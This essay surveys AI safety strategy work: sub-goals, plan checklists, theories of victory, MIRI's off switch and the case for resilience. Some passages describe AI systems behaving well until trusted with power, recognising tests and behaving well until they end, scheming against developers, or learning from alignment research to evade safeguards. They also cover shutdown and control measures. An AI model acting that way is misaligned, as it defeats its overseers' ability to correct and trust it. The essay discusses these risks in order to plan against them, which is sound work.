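# How to turn a high-level AI safety goal into concrete actions: the work of strategy

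## What strategy work is, and what makes something a plan

Strategy work in AI safety is the effort to connect a distant aim, such as keeping the risk of an AI catastrophe very low, with things particular people can do this month. Funders do it when they decide which projects to pay for, and a graduate does a little of it when she chooses between two jobs.

Several steps connect that aim to an ordinary task, such as an analyst telephoning data-centre engineers to ask whether their buildings have a master power switch that works without the computer network. Somebody may one day need to stop an AI system that is doing serious damage, and cutting the power to its machines is one way to do it. The switch should not depend on the network, because anyone who breaks into the network, human or AI, could then disable it. A government could require such switches, but officials will want to know how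 many sites lack one and what it costs to fit, so somebody has to ask. Luke Muehlhauser (2023) included this kind of switch in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* and added that, as far as he knew, most data centres had none.

Any step in the chain may fail. The system might copy itself abroad before anyone reaches the switch, or the operator might hesitate for an hour over the lost revenue. Strategy work means finding chains like this one and checking them before people spend years on them.

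The field "lacks a shared vocabulary", according to AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, so some definitions will help. A high-level goal is the end state the whole effort aims for. A sub-goal, which many writers call an "intermediate goal", is a more specific and actionable aim that should make the high-level goal more likely if achieved. One example is having independent power switches in the largest data centres. Sub-goals are useful because people often need something more specific to act on than "make AI go better" (Stein-Perlman, 2023, *Framing AI strategy*).

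### The dangers, and how much time there is

Loss of control is the danger that AI systems come to pursue goals nobody chose for them and that people can no longer stop them. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, describes one way this could happen, in which an AI behaves well until people have put it in charge of nearly everything (80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025). Misuse is the danger that people use AI to do harm, for instance by making a virus. States may also fight over AI, or stumble into war while racing for it. And a small group may use AI to seize power and keep it, since machines could do work that rulers once needed willing soldiers and officials to do.

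A plan that produces its first results in 2030 may come too late. Caleb Watney reports in his 2026 essay *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that researchers at AI companies see a realistic chance that AI will begin to improve itself in a loop within 12 to 24 months. AI agents already carry out long tasks on their own, and OpenAI's agents have coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days.

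### Four levels, and four parts of one of them

Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson define strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal" and place it second of four levels.

Values research comes first and is about what matters, such as how much people now alive should give up to spare later generations a catastrophe from AI. Its answers yield a high-level goal. Strategy research is about how best to reach that goal, such as whether to put effort first into slowing AI down or into ways of stopping a system that goes wrong. Tactics research is about how to achieve one of the sub-goals that strategy research identifies. The three authors give the example of reducing competition over human-level AI, where the tactical question is how the US and Chinese governments could come to trust each other on its development. Implementation is carrying out the work,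 which includes the analyst's phone calls. The authors acknowledge that there is no sharp border between strategy and tactics.

People who skip the strategy level still act on a model, but nobody has examined it. The authors' example is "when something seems important, try to persuade influential people of that". Acting on this model can do harm, because a clumsy approach to the wrong policymakers may leave governments less willing to take the danger seriously.

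Convergence Analysis, the research group the three authors were launching, later divided strategy research into components. The power switch can illustrate them.

- **Mapping the space** means listing the actions open to people and the consequences worth worrying about, including ways to backfire. Besides a switch on the wall there are shutdown functions built into the chips, which an attacker might block.
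- **Constructing strategies** means combining actions and putting them in order. A switch is of little use without a person who has the authority to throw it and a test that tells her when.
- **Modelling causality** means working out what the whole package would lead to, partly from what similar packages have done before.
- **Prioritizing** means comparing the packages by the good they can be expected to do.

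The group expects people to move back and forth among these. One member, answering a reader, guessed that modelling is the hardest, but warned that mapping is harder than it looks, because anyone can map part of the space and then overestimate how much they have covered.

A field has to decide how much strategy research to do before it acts. Rozendal and colleagues argue that this research is most valuable when people agree on the goal but do not yet know which actions serve it, and that tactics later become the more valuable focus. They had an interest in the answer, since they were founding an organisation to do strategy research. They also concede the main point against them, that dealing with policymakers teaches things no outside observer can learn. They reply that uninformed action may do irreversible damage, while general advice is further from implementation and so leaves more chances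 to correct a mistake. This seems to underestimate the harm general advice can do. A bad strategy can send a whole field's money and people the wrong way for years, whereas a bad tactic spoils one campaign. If the researchers Watney cites are right about the next 12 to 24 months, delay has become harmful too.

### Muehlhauser's complaint

In 2021 Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote that it was hard to know which sub-goals would "clearly increase the odds of eventual good outcomes from transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most funders are unsure how much good a grant will do, but Muehlhauser also faced disagreement among experts about whether reaching a given sub-goal would do good or harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier made this point in mathematical terms, writing that for many key parameters "we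 are radically uncertain even about their sign" (quoted in Rozendal et al.).

In 2022, for example, Muehlhauser weakly favoured American subsidies for chip factories and AI research. By April 2023 he weakly expected them to do harm, partly because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner, and he said more analysis could change his mind again. A donor who had spent the year in between lobbying for subsidies on his advice would have been pushing in the wrong direction, according to his later view. Around 2022, the course team at AI Safety Fundamentals reported that grantmakers and policy professionals often named this lack of clarity as the key bottleneck on their work, or one of a few. The team also cited an expert's estimate that fewer than 20 people worked full-time on the big questions of AI strategy at organisations with more than one member.

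Do funders still say so? Much less than they did. Muehlhauser himself wrote in April 2023 that "much has changed", and listed twelve policy goals that he tentatively favoured, among them licences for developing the most capable models and compulsory reports of AI incidents. He attached a warning that none had received enough scrutiny and that their effects could turn out to be harmful on balance. By 2025 Karnofsky was telling 80,000 Hours that the old shortage of concrete work had reversed, and he named 39 projects he wanted to see, such as training deceptive AI models in order to learn how to detect deception. (His wife co-founded Anthropic, which gives him a large financial stake in a company that does some of this work.)

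Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its head of AI safety grantmaking reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, expects over $1 billion for 2026, and says staff time is the main constraint on the work. EA Funds, which pools donations, sees a shortage of organisations and founders.

This doesn't mean anyone has settled which sub-goals are good. Coefficient Giving says it is hurrying because transformative AI may come sooner than people thought and a wave of new donations may be on its way, but neither reason bears on whether a given sub-goal helps. The real improvement is in technical research, where Karnofsky says people can now tell whether they have solved their problem. Even there, building a working deception detector doesn't necessarily lower the risk of catastrophe.

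In policy, it is still unclear which specific measures would help. Watney, Coefficient Giving's head of public policy, finds it "surprisingly hard" to know which technical limits would be good to enforce today. He recalls that two or three years ago, the consensus in AI safety was to include research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) in models' training data, so that the models would understand what people wanted of them. The emerging view is that this research should be left out, because models can also learn from it how to evade the safeguards it describes. The AI Futures Project is entirely comfortable with only a few specific policies.

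### From a list of aims to a plan

A group that has chosen its sub-goals still needs a plan. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, defines a plan as a set of actions that answers "who does what, when, how and why?" The "why" covers both how the action serves the wider goal and the actor's motive for taking it. BlueDot avoids the word "strategy" because so many people take it to mean a set of goals. Its plan is for the whole field, with different people doing different things that fit together. The analyst with the telephone needs only a place in that plan and some assurance that other people are working on the other steps.

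BlueDot offers two checklists for plans, one with four essential criteria (SAFE) and one with five that are good to have (CRISP). It gives no evidence that plans that meet the criteria work better in practice, so they are best used as questions for catching obvious faults. Here is how they apply to a short, bad plan, "solve alignment, then regulate".

| Criterion | What it requires | "Solve alignment, then regulate" |
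|---|---|---|
| **S**ufficient | If people carry out every action, the world ends up in a good state, with misuse, authoritarianism and loss of control all dealt with | An AI that does what its user intends will also do it for a terrorist or a dictator. "Regulate" might deal with both or with neither |
| **A**ction-orientated | Readers can find their own next step | There are no steps and no people |
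| **F**easible | The actors could plausibly do it, without acting strongly against their own interests | Nobody can judge. Companies have no stated reason to accept the rules |
| **E**ncompassing | It covers all the actions needed, in every country, until the world is safe | No rules apply while the research goes on, however long that takes |
| **C**lear | Newcomers quickly grasp it and their part in it | Easy to read, but a newcomer has no part |
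| **R**obust | It survives the failure of some of its pieces | If the research fails, the second half never starts |
| **I**nformed | It rests on evidence, and people can tell early whether it is working | Nobody could tell in a year's time whether it was on course |
| **S**pecific | It has enough detail for people to judge whether to join, and some will see that it is not for them | Everyone in AI safety could claim to be following it already |
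| **P**ositive | It offers a future worth wanting, beyond survival | It offers none |

A repaired version might run like this:

> From January to June 2027, two independent testing organisations and the five largest AI companies agree on common tests for sabotage by AI systems, for help with biological weapons, and for hidden loyalty to one person or faction. The companies take part because one shared set of tests costs them less than several, and because large customers want the results. Meanwhile, lawyers at two think tanks draft a US bill that requires the tests, incident reports, and an independent power switch at the largest data centres. They brief staff of both parties and keep the text ready for the week when some accident makes AI a political priority. Once the bill passes, American diplomats offer the tests to other governments. If fewer than three companies have run the tests by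 June, the lawyers stop relying on voluntary agreement and the testers publish the names of the companies that refused.

This is a plan because a lawyer or a tester can find her next step in it, a specialist in the welfare of AI systems can see that it is not for her, and everyone will know by June whether the first part has worked. It also has a second route if the first one fails. But it is less robust than it looks, because the testers and the think tanks are probably funded by donations, and much of that money depends on how well AI companies do. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) begins with this worry, considering the chance that the leading AI companies lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years.

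The plan is also plainly not sufficient. Tests can reveal a dangerous system but cannot make it safe, and a government faces no penalty for declining the diplomats' offer. Requiring that models that fail be kept out of use, and penalizing countries that will not join, would bring the plan closer to sufficient but make it less feasible, because each addition asks somebody powerful to act against their own interests. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky sees no way to reach a really low level of risk unless government policy plays an important part, and he also thinks that many of the people building AI do not want to slow down. Applied strictly, the two criteria together might rule out every plan.

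But what is feasible changes. A law changes what is in a company's interest, and laws that look impossible can pass quickly after a shock. Watney points out that the United States created NASA within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik. So a plan may include a step that nobody could take today, as long as it states what would make the step possible and who will be ready to act when that happens. A plan to wait for a crisis is no better than "solve alignment somehow" if it leaves out these details.

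Other criteria conflict as well. Opponents can also learn from a clear, public plan. A company that reads the repaired version in January will know that it only has to stall until June. A plan that is both specific and comprehensive must set out actions for years that planners can only guess about, so it will easily fail if they guess wrong. Watney distrusts master plans for this reason, and would rather build institutions that can change course as the facts change. On its own, "build wise, capable institutions" is the kind of aim that BlueDot complains about, but Watney adds specifics, such as about $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's body for assessing AI. Stein-Perlman suggests a compromise he calls a playbook, which contains a plan for each state of the world that people might observe. A playbook is easier to adapt than a single plan,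 but it takes longer to write and is harder for a newcomer to follow.

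## Choosing the high-level goal

Someone who wants to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe very low still has to make that goal more specific. She has to decide whether to aim for a particular state of the world or only avoid bad ones, which dangers to count, how far ahead to plan, and how much risk to accept at the end. People who answer these questions differently can work against each other without noticing. For example, two people might both call their work AI safety while one campaigns for companies to release their models openly, so that no company holds too much power, and the other campaigns for licences that would make open release illegal.

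### What to aim at, and for how long

Most writers define the goal as an outcome to avoid, because nearly everyone rejects extinction but people disagree about what a good future looks like. However, a measure against one danger can increase another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes this tradeoff for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. Making an AGI obedient lowers the risk of losing control of it, but may give its owners more power than any human should hold. A planner whose only goal is to prevent an AI takeover could therefore succeed and still leave a dictator in control of the world. Competition between states adds to the problem, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), because states that put power first tend to gain influence over those that do not. A planner who instead aims for a particular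 state of the world has to say who controls the AI in it, so she faces this problem from the start.

Writers also differ on which dangers to plan for. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essays on the alignment problem, plans only for loss of control. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues list AI takeover, wars arising from competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher add misuse in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give more weight to inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press.

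Planners also differ in how far ahead they plan. Carlsmith plans up to the point where people can safely enjoy the benefits of a minimal form of superintelligence, which is AI far better than experts at every kind of mental work. Barnett and Scher plan as far as a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development and largely leave the rest to the future. Narayanan and Kapoor choose not to plan beyond a world with much better AI than today's. They write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity. A nearer goal is easier to check, but it can leave people without a plan for what comes after it. Carlsmith points out that people who achieve a global pause would still need such a plan.

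### How much risk to leave

Suppose a plan works, but a 1% chance of catastrophe remains each year afterwards. The chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%.

| Risk each year | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

A yearly risk that sounds tolerable may be intolerable if it never falls, because it accumulates. But if the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years, the total never exceeds about 18%. A planner can therefore accept a dangerous decade if she has good reason to think that the danger will shrink afterward.

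The calculation also assumes that the risk in each year is independent of what happened in earlier years. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish this kind of risk from uncertainty about whether a danger exists. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. No measurement will settle the chance of nuclear war in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, where an AI's goals differ disastrously from people's, in the same class as the asteroid. If there is a 10% chance that AI takeover is a real danger, which would then strike with 10% probability each year, and a 90% chance that it is no danger, the risk in the first year is still 1%, but the risk over a century is about 10% instead of 63%. Anyone who quotes a yearly figure should say which kind of uncertainty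 it reflects.

### Theories of victory

In a 2024 essay for Convergence Analysis, Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock urged people in AI governance to state their theory of victory. A theory of victory is a high-level goal and a plausible account of how people could reach it. Military planners use the term for the conditions of winning a war and the broad way to bring them about. The essay is one of the readings for *Visions of Victory*, a unit in a BlueDot course.

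Katzke and Bullock set conditions for both the goal and the account of how to reach it. The goal should be a state in which the risk of extinction or permanent ruin from AI stays negligible, either for good or for long enough that people can plan carefully. They want an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. Even a thousand years means a risk of about 0.1% a year, or nearly 10% a century. The goal should also keep options open, so that nobody locks in a bad or mediocre future. The account of how to get there must be feasible and clear enough that people know what to do, much as BlueDot asks of a plan. That rules out persuading every AI company to voluntarily stop at once, and hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier. Since nobody knows how fast AI will advance or how hard it will be to control, the theory may have to be a playbook like Stein-Perlman's, with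 a different goal for each set of circumstances.

Katzke and Bullock argue for this partly on practical grounds. A chess beginner can learn one standard opening more easily than she can memorise every trap. Groups that state their theories can also discover that they are pursuing incompatible ones. Katzke and Bullock discuss three theories without choosing between them.

One possible goal is a moratorium, in which countries agree to stop AI development beyond some threshold and control the chips needed to cross it. A reader of the essay pointed out that algorithms keep improving, so a permanent ban might eventually have to cover home computers, but guessed that controlling data centres alone might be enough for 10 or 20 years. A moratorium limited to data centres would therefore buy time, and a planner would have to say what the time was for.

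Another is what they call an AI Leviathan, a single well-controlled AI, or an agency equipped with one, that enforces the ban on everyone else. It deals with enforcement, but a mistake in building it might be impossible to undo. Katzke and Bullock say it is not worth attempting if the first such system is more likely to have harmful goals than a moratorium is to succeed without it. But they should compare the chance that the system goes wrong with the chance that the moratorium fails, and allow for which failure would be worse. If the system has a 30% chance of going wrong and a moratorium has a 20% chance of working, then by their rule we should reject the Leviathan, even though it has a 70% chance of succeeding.

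The last is defensive acceleration, an idea from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The aim is to develop defences, such as secure software and protection against engineered diseases, faster than others develop means of attack. This doesn't require anyone to enforce a worldwide ban. But it is often hard to tell in advance whether a technology will help the defender or the attacker, and profit-seeking companies have little reason to care. Katzke and Bullock suspect that defensive acceleration would work better alongside another theory than alone.

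Another reader objected to the whole approach, arguing that generals build theories of victory by studying what failed in earlier wars, and with AI there are no earlier wars to study. The atomic bomb offers a partial test, because in 1945 nobody had experience of a nuclear arms race either. Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States use its temporary monopoly to impose disarmament on every country outside a close alliance, fighting one or two short wars if necessary. The physicist Niels Bohr tried to bring about early cooperation with the Soviet Union. Neither man succeeded, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, with help from spies at Los Alamos. The two countries then relied on deterrence, which nobody had shown to be safe. It has now lasted 77 years without a nuclear war, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even with a 1% risk of war every year,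 the world would have had about a 46% chance of avoiding one for that long.

The objection is partly right. A theory of victory for AI has no record of success, and the nuclear ones drawn up in similar ignorance did not come true. But parts of such a theory have precedents. Treaties have kept the number of nuclear states small, though they have done less to make those states disarm, and this record is directly relevant to a moratorium. An AI Leviathan has no precedent at all, so the objection is strongest there. The same objection applies to every other way of choosing a goal, including not choosing one.

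### The goals on offer

Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, set out nine "strategic visions" for getting safely through the arrival of powerful AI. BlueDot describes the visions as lying on two scales, one from private to government control of AI development and the other from a single centralised project to many separate ones. The think tank rates each vision on the risk of AI takeover, the risk of war, the concentration of power, and feasibility. Some policies, such as better cybersecurity at AI companies, look good under almost all nine. The value of others depends on the vision. For example, a bigger American lead over China is less valuable to someone who wants to preserve a balance of power.

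Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards human extinction as the likely result of building superintelligence soon. They compare four courses the world might take:

| Course | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI projects everywhere, then probably use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
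| US national project | The US government races to superintelligence and tries to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Governments leave most decisions to AI companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Rival states keep each other's AI weak by threatening to wreck advanced projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Bad lock-in" means that harmful values or a harmful regime become permanent. On these ratings, the halt is at least as good as every alternative on all four dangers, so a planner who accepted them would choose it however she weighed the dangers. But the ratings describe a halt that countries have already achieved, and they do not cover feasibility. Barnett and Scher do list "difficult to implement" and "not a complete strategy" among the halt's drawbacks, and accept that there is currently too little political will for one.

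This is why they ask first for the off switch, meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to shut down dangerous projects worldwide. It would take years to build, and people could support it without agreeing on when to use it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats the preference and describes some of the mechanisms, such as tracking advanced chips and restricting publication of certain algorithmic discoveries. In a footnote, MIRI concedes that chip controls are promising because few companies can make the chips, and that they would be much less promising if production spread.

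Barnett and Scher's criticisms of the other courses are useful even to readers who don't share their fears. A national project would have to keep its lead, prevent theft, avoid provoking a war, control AI that is rapidly improving itself, and turn its technical lead into lasting power. Failure at any of these could be disastrous. They argue that threats of sabotage require security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI but weak enough for rival states to watch the project and break in. They do not expect the light touch to last, because governments will want control once AI matters enough to their armies.

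Carlsmith considers two outcomes acceptable and prefers the first, victory, which means avoiding loss of control and getting the main benefits of superintelligence. The second, costly non-failure, means avoiding loss of control but giving up some of those benefits, for example by never building superintelligent agents. A permanent halt would be costly non-failure, and he would accept one if victory proved not to be achievable. He also sees a temporary halt as a possible stage on the way to victory.

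Carlsmith also gives a way to think about not knowing how hard the problem is. The overall chance of success is found by multiplying the probability of each level of difficulty by the chance that people would cope with it, then adding up the results. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that controlling advanced AI is easy, a 30% chance that it is moderately hard and a 20% chance that it is extremely hard. A plan that works 95%, 60% and 0% of the time in these cases has a 65.5% chance of success overall. A plan that works 85%, 65% and 30% of the time has a 68% chance, although it does worse in the most likely case. Carlsmith is disturbed by how many approaches amount to dying if the problem is hard, though he doesn't demand safety at every level of difficulty.

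### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would not choose any of these goals. They expect AI to change the world as electricity did, over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and working methods around it.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that policymakers face a dilemma. Central control of AI might contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power, which the paper considers the greatest danger if AI is an ordinary technology that people use for their own ends. Open models and competition spread power but could let a dangerous system loose. The paper therefore recommends resilience, the capacity to take a shock and keep functioning. Most of the measures it proposes would help whatever AI turns out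 to be, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early-warning systems and more technical expertise in government. It also recommends cautiously promoting open models and a variety of regulators, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently.

They reject policies that restrict powerful AI to a few actors. They argue that enforcement would need unprecedented cooperation, because the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. By that standard, the off switch is more controversial than MIRI suggests, because it would need far-reaching powers of inspection. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) makes the related complaint that grand stories about AI's future narrow the range of policies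 people consider.

Resilience makes sense for disasters that people can recover from and learn from, but it offers much less against those they cannot. The case for it therefore depends on AI failing in small ways first, which Narayanan and Kapoor think it will. They expect that a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would be sent back for repair long before anyone trusted it with something important. An AI that deliberately behaved well until it had power would not be caught this way, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem, partly because engineers can examine a system from the inside. Barnett and Scher, however, believe that nobody knows how to read an AI's motives, even in principle.

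The argument from slow adoption also has a gap, because an AI company can use its own models at once, even though a hospital may take decades to reorganise itself around AI. Winter and Bullock (2026) report in *Radical Optionality* that engineers at some leading companies say existing AI already writes a large majority of the code for the next generation. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that faster research matters less because most risk comes from putting AI to use in the world, but this doesn't address the risk from a dangerous system that is still inside the company.

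Winter and Charlie Bullock (not the Bullock who wrote with Katzke) start from nearly the opposite forecast, that there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, but give quite similar advice. They think governments should hold off heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on the people, information and legal powers they would need to regulate well later. They argue that the stakes justify even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing. They oppose a moratorium, but say its supporters should also back this programme because a moratorium has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. A reader of the newsletter AI Frontiers identified the plan's weak point, that governments must eventually decide when to use the powers they have built. Keeping options open is a sensible interim goal, but someone has to write down the conditions under which governments should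 move beyond it.

### The beliefs that divide them

Much of this disagreement comes down to a few questions of fact. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort experts into three camps. People in the dominance camp expect the first state or company with superintelligence to overpower all others. The extinction camp agrees that superintelligence is coming soon and will be immensely powerful, but doubts that anyone will be able to control it. The replacement camp expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the military balance or ending civilisation. (Andrea Miotti, one of the four authors, has argued for a pause elsewhere.)

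The choice of goal therefore depends mostly on how soon AI will become overwhelmingly powerful and whether people will be able to control it. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares three strategies using two similar factors, the time until advanced AI arrives and the difficulty of alignment. A planner who expects fast progress and easy control has some reason to want her own country to win the race. If she comes to think that control is hard, a halt becomes attractive, because the winner would seem to be the first to lose control of its AI. If she expects slow progress, a strategy of building resilience has time to work.

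The choice of goal also depends on whether attack is easier than defence. Barnett and Scher are sceptical of defensive acceleration because they think biological weapons are easier to make than to defend against. Someone who disagreed would worry much less about a world with many competing AI developers.

The evidence does not settle whether people will keep control of AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, which concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Choosing a goal that makes sense only at one of these extremes therefore requires more confidence than the evidence supports. Even with perfect knowledge, some disagreement over goals would remain, because people differ over how much freedom to give up for a small reduction in risk.

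### Three tests for a goal

A common mistake is to name an institution as the goal, such as "a CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. The AI Futures Project complains that people discuss such institutions without saying how the world would set them up or later move on from them. A strategist can find this and other faults by asking whether anyone would recognise the goal once they had reached it, whether it excludes any current work, and what would make its supporters abandon it.

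"AI goes well" fails all three tests. "A resilient society" does better, because it rules out strict licensing of powerful models, and Narayanan and Kapoor have tried to make predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. But nobody could say when society had become resilient enough.

A small foundation that leans towards an off switch might write this instead:

> By 2032, inspectors from at least two rival powers can find and stop any AI training project above an agreed size within 24 hours, anywhere in the world, and have shown in unannounced drills that they can do it.

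The drills let the foundation tell whether it has met this goal. A yearly risk below one in a thousand, which an earlier draft might have set as the target, belongs instead in the foundation's reasoning about how ambitious to be, because nobody could measure it. The goal also means that the foundation would stop paying for the open release of the most capable models, however much that helps small companies, and would turn down a proposal for a secret national project.

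The third question is harder to answer honestly, because the answer may put the foundation's own staff out of work. Parikh asks a similar question in *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, where he describes what he would need to see to think each rival plan a good one. The foundation could write that it will drop the goal if developers can build dangerous systems on computers too small for inspectors to find, or if chip production spreads to countries that refuse inspection. It should also say what it would do next, since by then it might have very little time to choose another goal.

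## Finding what stands in the way

A foundation that wants inspectors to be able to stop any large AI training project by 2032 first needs a diagnosis, which explains why nobody has reached that goal already and names the main obstacle. Without one, it can't know whether to pay for a school for inspectors, a draft treaty or something else. Perhaps nobody has the equipment to tell from outside what a data centre is doing. Perhaps governments see too little danger to let foreigners into their best laboratories, or they accept the danger but expect their rivals to cheat. If the equipment is missing, the foundation should hire engineers, but the finished equipment will go unused if governments see too little danger.

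### Rumelt's three parts

In *Good Strategy/Bad Strategy* (2011), the management scholar Richard Rumelt argues that any good strategy has three parts. The diagnosis explains the challenge and identifies the one or two aspects that matter most. The guiding policy is the general approach to overcoming that challenge. Coherent actions are steps that carry out the policy and support one another.

In *The perils of bad strategy*, published in McKinsey Quarterly, Rumelt gives the example of Nvidia in the mid-1990s, a struggling start-up whose first product had failed. The diagnosis was that Nvidia was losing the performance race in 3-D graphics chips. Its guiding policy was to release a better chip every six months, while the rest of the industry took 18. To do this, it set up three development teams on overlapping schedules and spent heavily on simulation to avoid delays in manufacturing. It also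 took back the writing of driver software from the firms that made its circuit boards, because waiting for working drivers could have held up each chip for months.

Rumelt counts the actions as part of the strategy, whereas Rozendal and colleagues treat implementation as a separate level. Executives often tell Rumelt that their strategy is sound but the execution is poor. He thinks they have usually set some targets and called them a strategy.

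International Harvester, an American maker of farm machinery and trucks, made a plan without diagnosing its problems. In 1979 its planners combined the plans of five divisions into one thick document. The company planned to strengthen its dealers, cut costs and raise its share of the farm-equipment market from 16% to 20%, and a graph projected an immediate recovery in profits. The document did not mention the company's grossly inefficient factories or its labour relations, which Rumelt calls the worst in US industry. Those problems had long kept its profit margin at about half that of its competitors. After a six-month strike the company began to collapse and sold its farm-equipment business.

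BlueDot's *A playbook for field strategy* describes jumping from "what success looks like" to "what should we do" as the most common failure in strategy work. Suppose success means that every AI company tests its most capable models for dangerous behaviour before using them. Someone who jumps straight to action might pay for more tests. But more tests of the same kind wouldn't help if the companies already have good tests and no reason to act on the results, or if the models recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

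People skip diagnosis partly because it is unpleasant. In *Avoiding fluff is surest route to success*, the economist John Kay points out that diagnosis demands honesty, which is hard in a group of competitive people, while announcing an aspiration is easy. Kay also warns against stopping at a symptom, such as a falling market share. The diagnosis "AI companies are racing each other" stops at a symptom too, because it doesn't explain why none of them slows down.

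Rumelt chose his stories knowing how they ended. A company can diagnose its problem correctly and still go bankrupt, and Nvidia's three teams could have produced three bad chips. So the stories illustrate the method well but are weak evidence that it works. The argument for diagnosis doesn't depend on them, though, because someone who doesn't know what the obstacle is can only remove it by luck.

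### Fifty calls in fifty days

BlueDot wrote its playbook for people who want to produce a strategy for a whole field without being appointed to. The strategist reads, interviews people and writes during the same period. She takes notes in single-sentence bullet points, sorts them into groups, and lists whatever confuses her so she can ask about it in the interviews.

BlueDot believes the most important insights are in people's heads or private documents, so she should aim for 50 calls with experts in her first 50 days of full-time work. She opens each call with a broad question that doesn't give away her own view. For example, she might ask the expert to imagine that the field has solved the problem in ten years, and to name the most important thing that has to happen next year. Then she follows up on one specific thing in the answer. She also prepares sharper questions about where a paper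 conflicts with her intuition. In the last five minutes she asks for names, such as the person the expert turns to when stuck. Straight after the call she sends the expert a complete introduction email of under 100 words to forward. She offers each new contact a meeting the next day, though BlueDot admits this may annoy people.

After the first few calls she writes a rough draft that answers six questions, which BlueDot adapted from Rumelt:

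1. What precisely is the problem?
2. If the field succeeds in 5 to 10 years, what will be different about the world?
3. Where do things stand today, including who is working on the problem and what they have tried?
4. What is the biggest obstacle between here and success?
5. What approach could overcome it, and why would it work?
6. What needs to happen in the next 6 to 12 months?

The experts she has interviewed then comment on the draft. BlueDot warns that she may have to rewrite everything from scratch a few times, and expects a clear result after some weeks or months.

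BlueDot has used the playbook to draft strategies for three measures against pandemics: disinfecting air with ultraviolet light, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and early-warning systems. It uses the drafts to guide where it sends talented people and which new projects it helps launch. BlueDot reports no measured results, such as a project that did better because of a draft. It suggests gauging progress by whether experts spend a long time in the document, debate each other in the comments and ask to share it. But a draft that gets the obstacle wrong could attract the same attention.

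The chain of introductions may also mislead the strategist. Experts tend to recommend people they admire, who often share their assumptions, so 50 calls can yield far fewer than 50 independent opinions. She could partly correct for this by also asking each expert to name the most capable person who thinks the expert is wrong.

BlueDot hopes the process will end with widespread support from the field's most influential people, but seeking agreement can ruin a diagnosis. Rumelt describes a 1992 meeting at Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker that was losing ground to personal computers. In his simplified account, three executives disagreed about what to do. One wanted to keep selling complete computer systems, another wanted to solve customers' problems, and the third wanted to concentrate on chips. A majority preferred solutions to systems, another preferred systems to chips, and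 another preferred chips to solutions, so each option would have lost a vote to one of the others. The chief executive had asked for consensus, and the group agreed on a commitment to "high-quality products and services". A field has no chief executive to break such a deadlock, so the strategist has to name the biggest obstacle herself and record who disagrees.

### Carlsmith's model

Fifty experts on AI will name many obstacles, and Carlsmith's model helps sort them. The problem profile is how hard it inherently is to avoid losing control of AI, including whether ordinary training tends to produce AIs that secretly scheme against their developers. The competence profile is how well people respond. In the earlier invented calculation, the probabilities of an easy, moderate or extremely hard problem described the problem profile, and each plan's success rates described competence. People can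 study the problem profile but cannot change it, so a plan can remove only obstacles in the competence profile.

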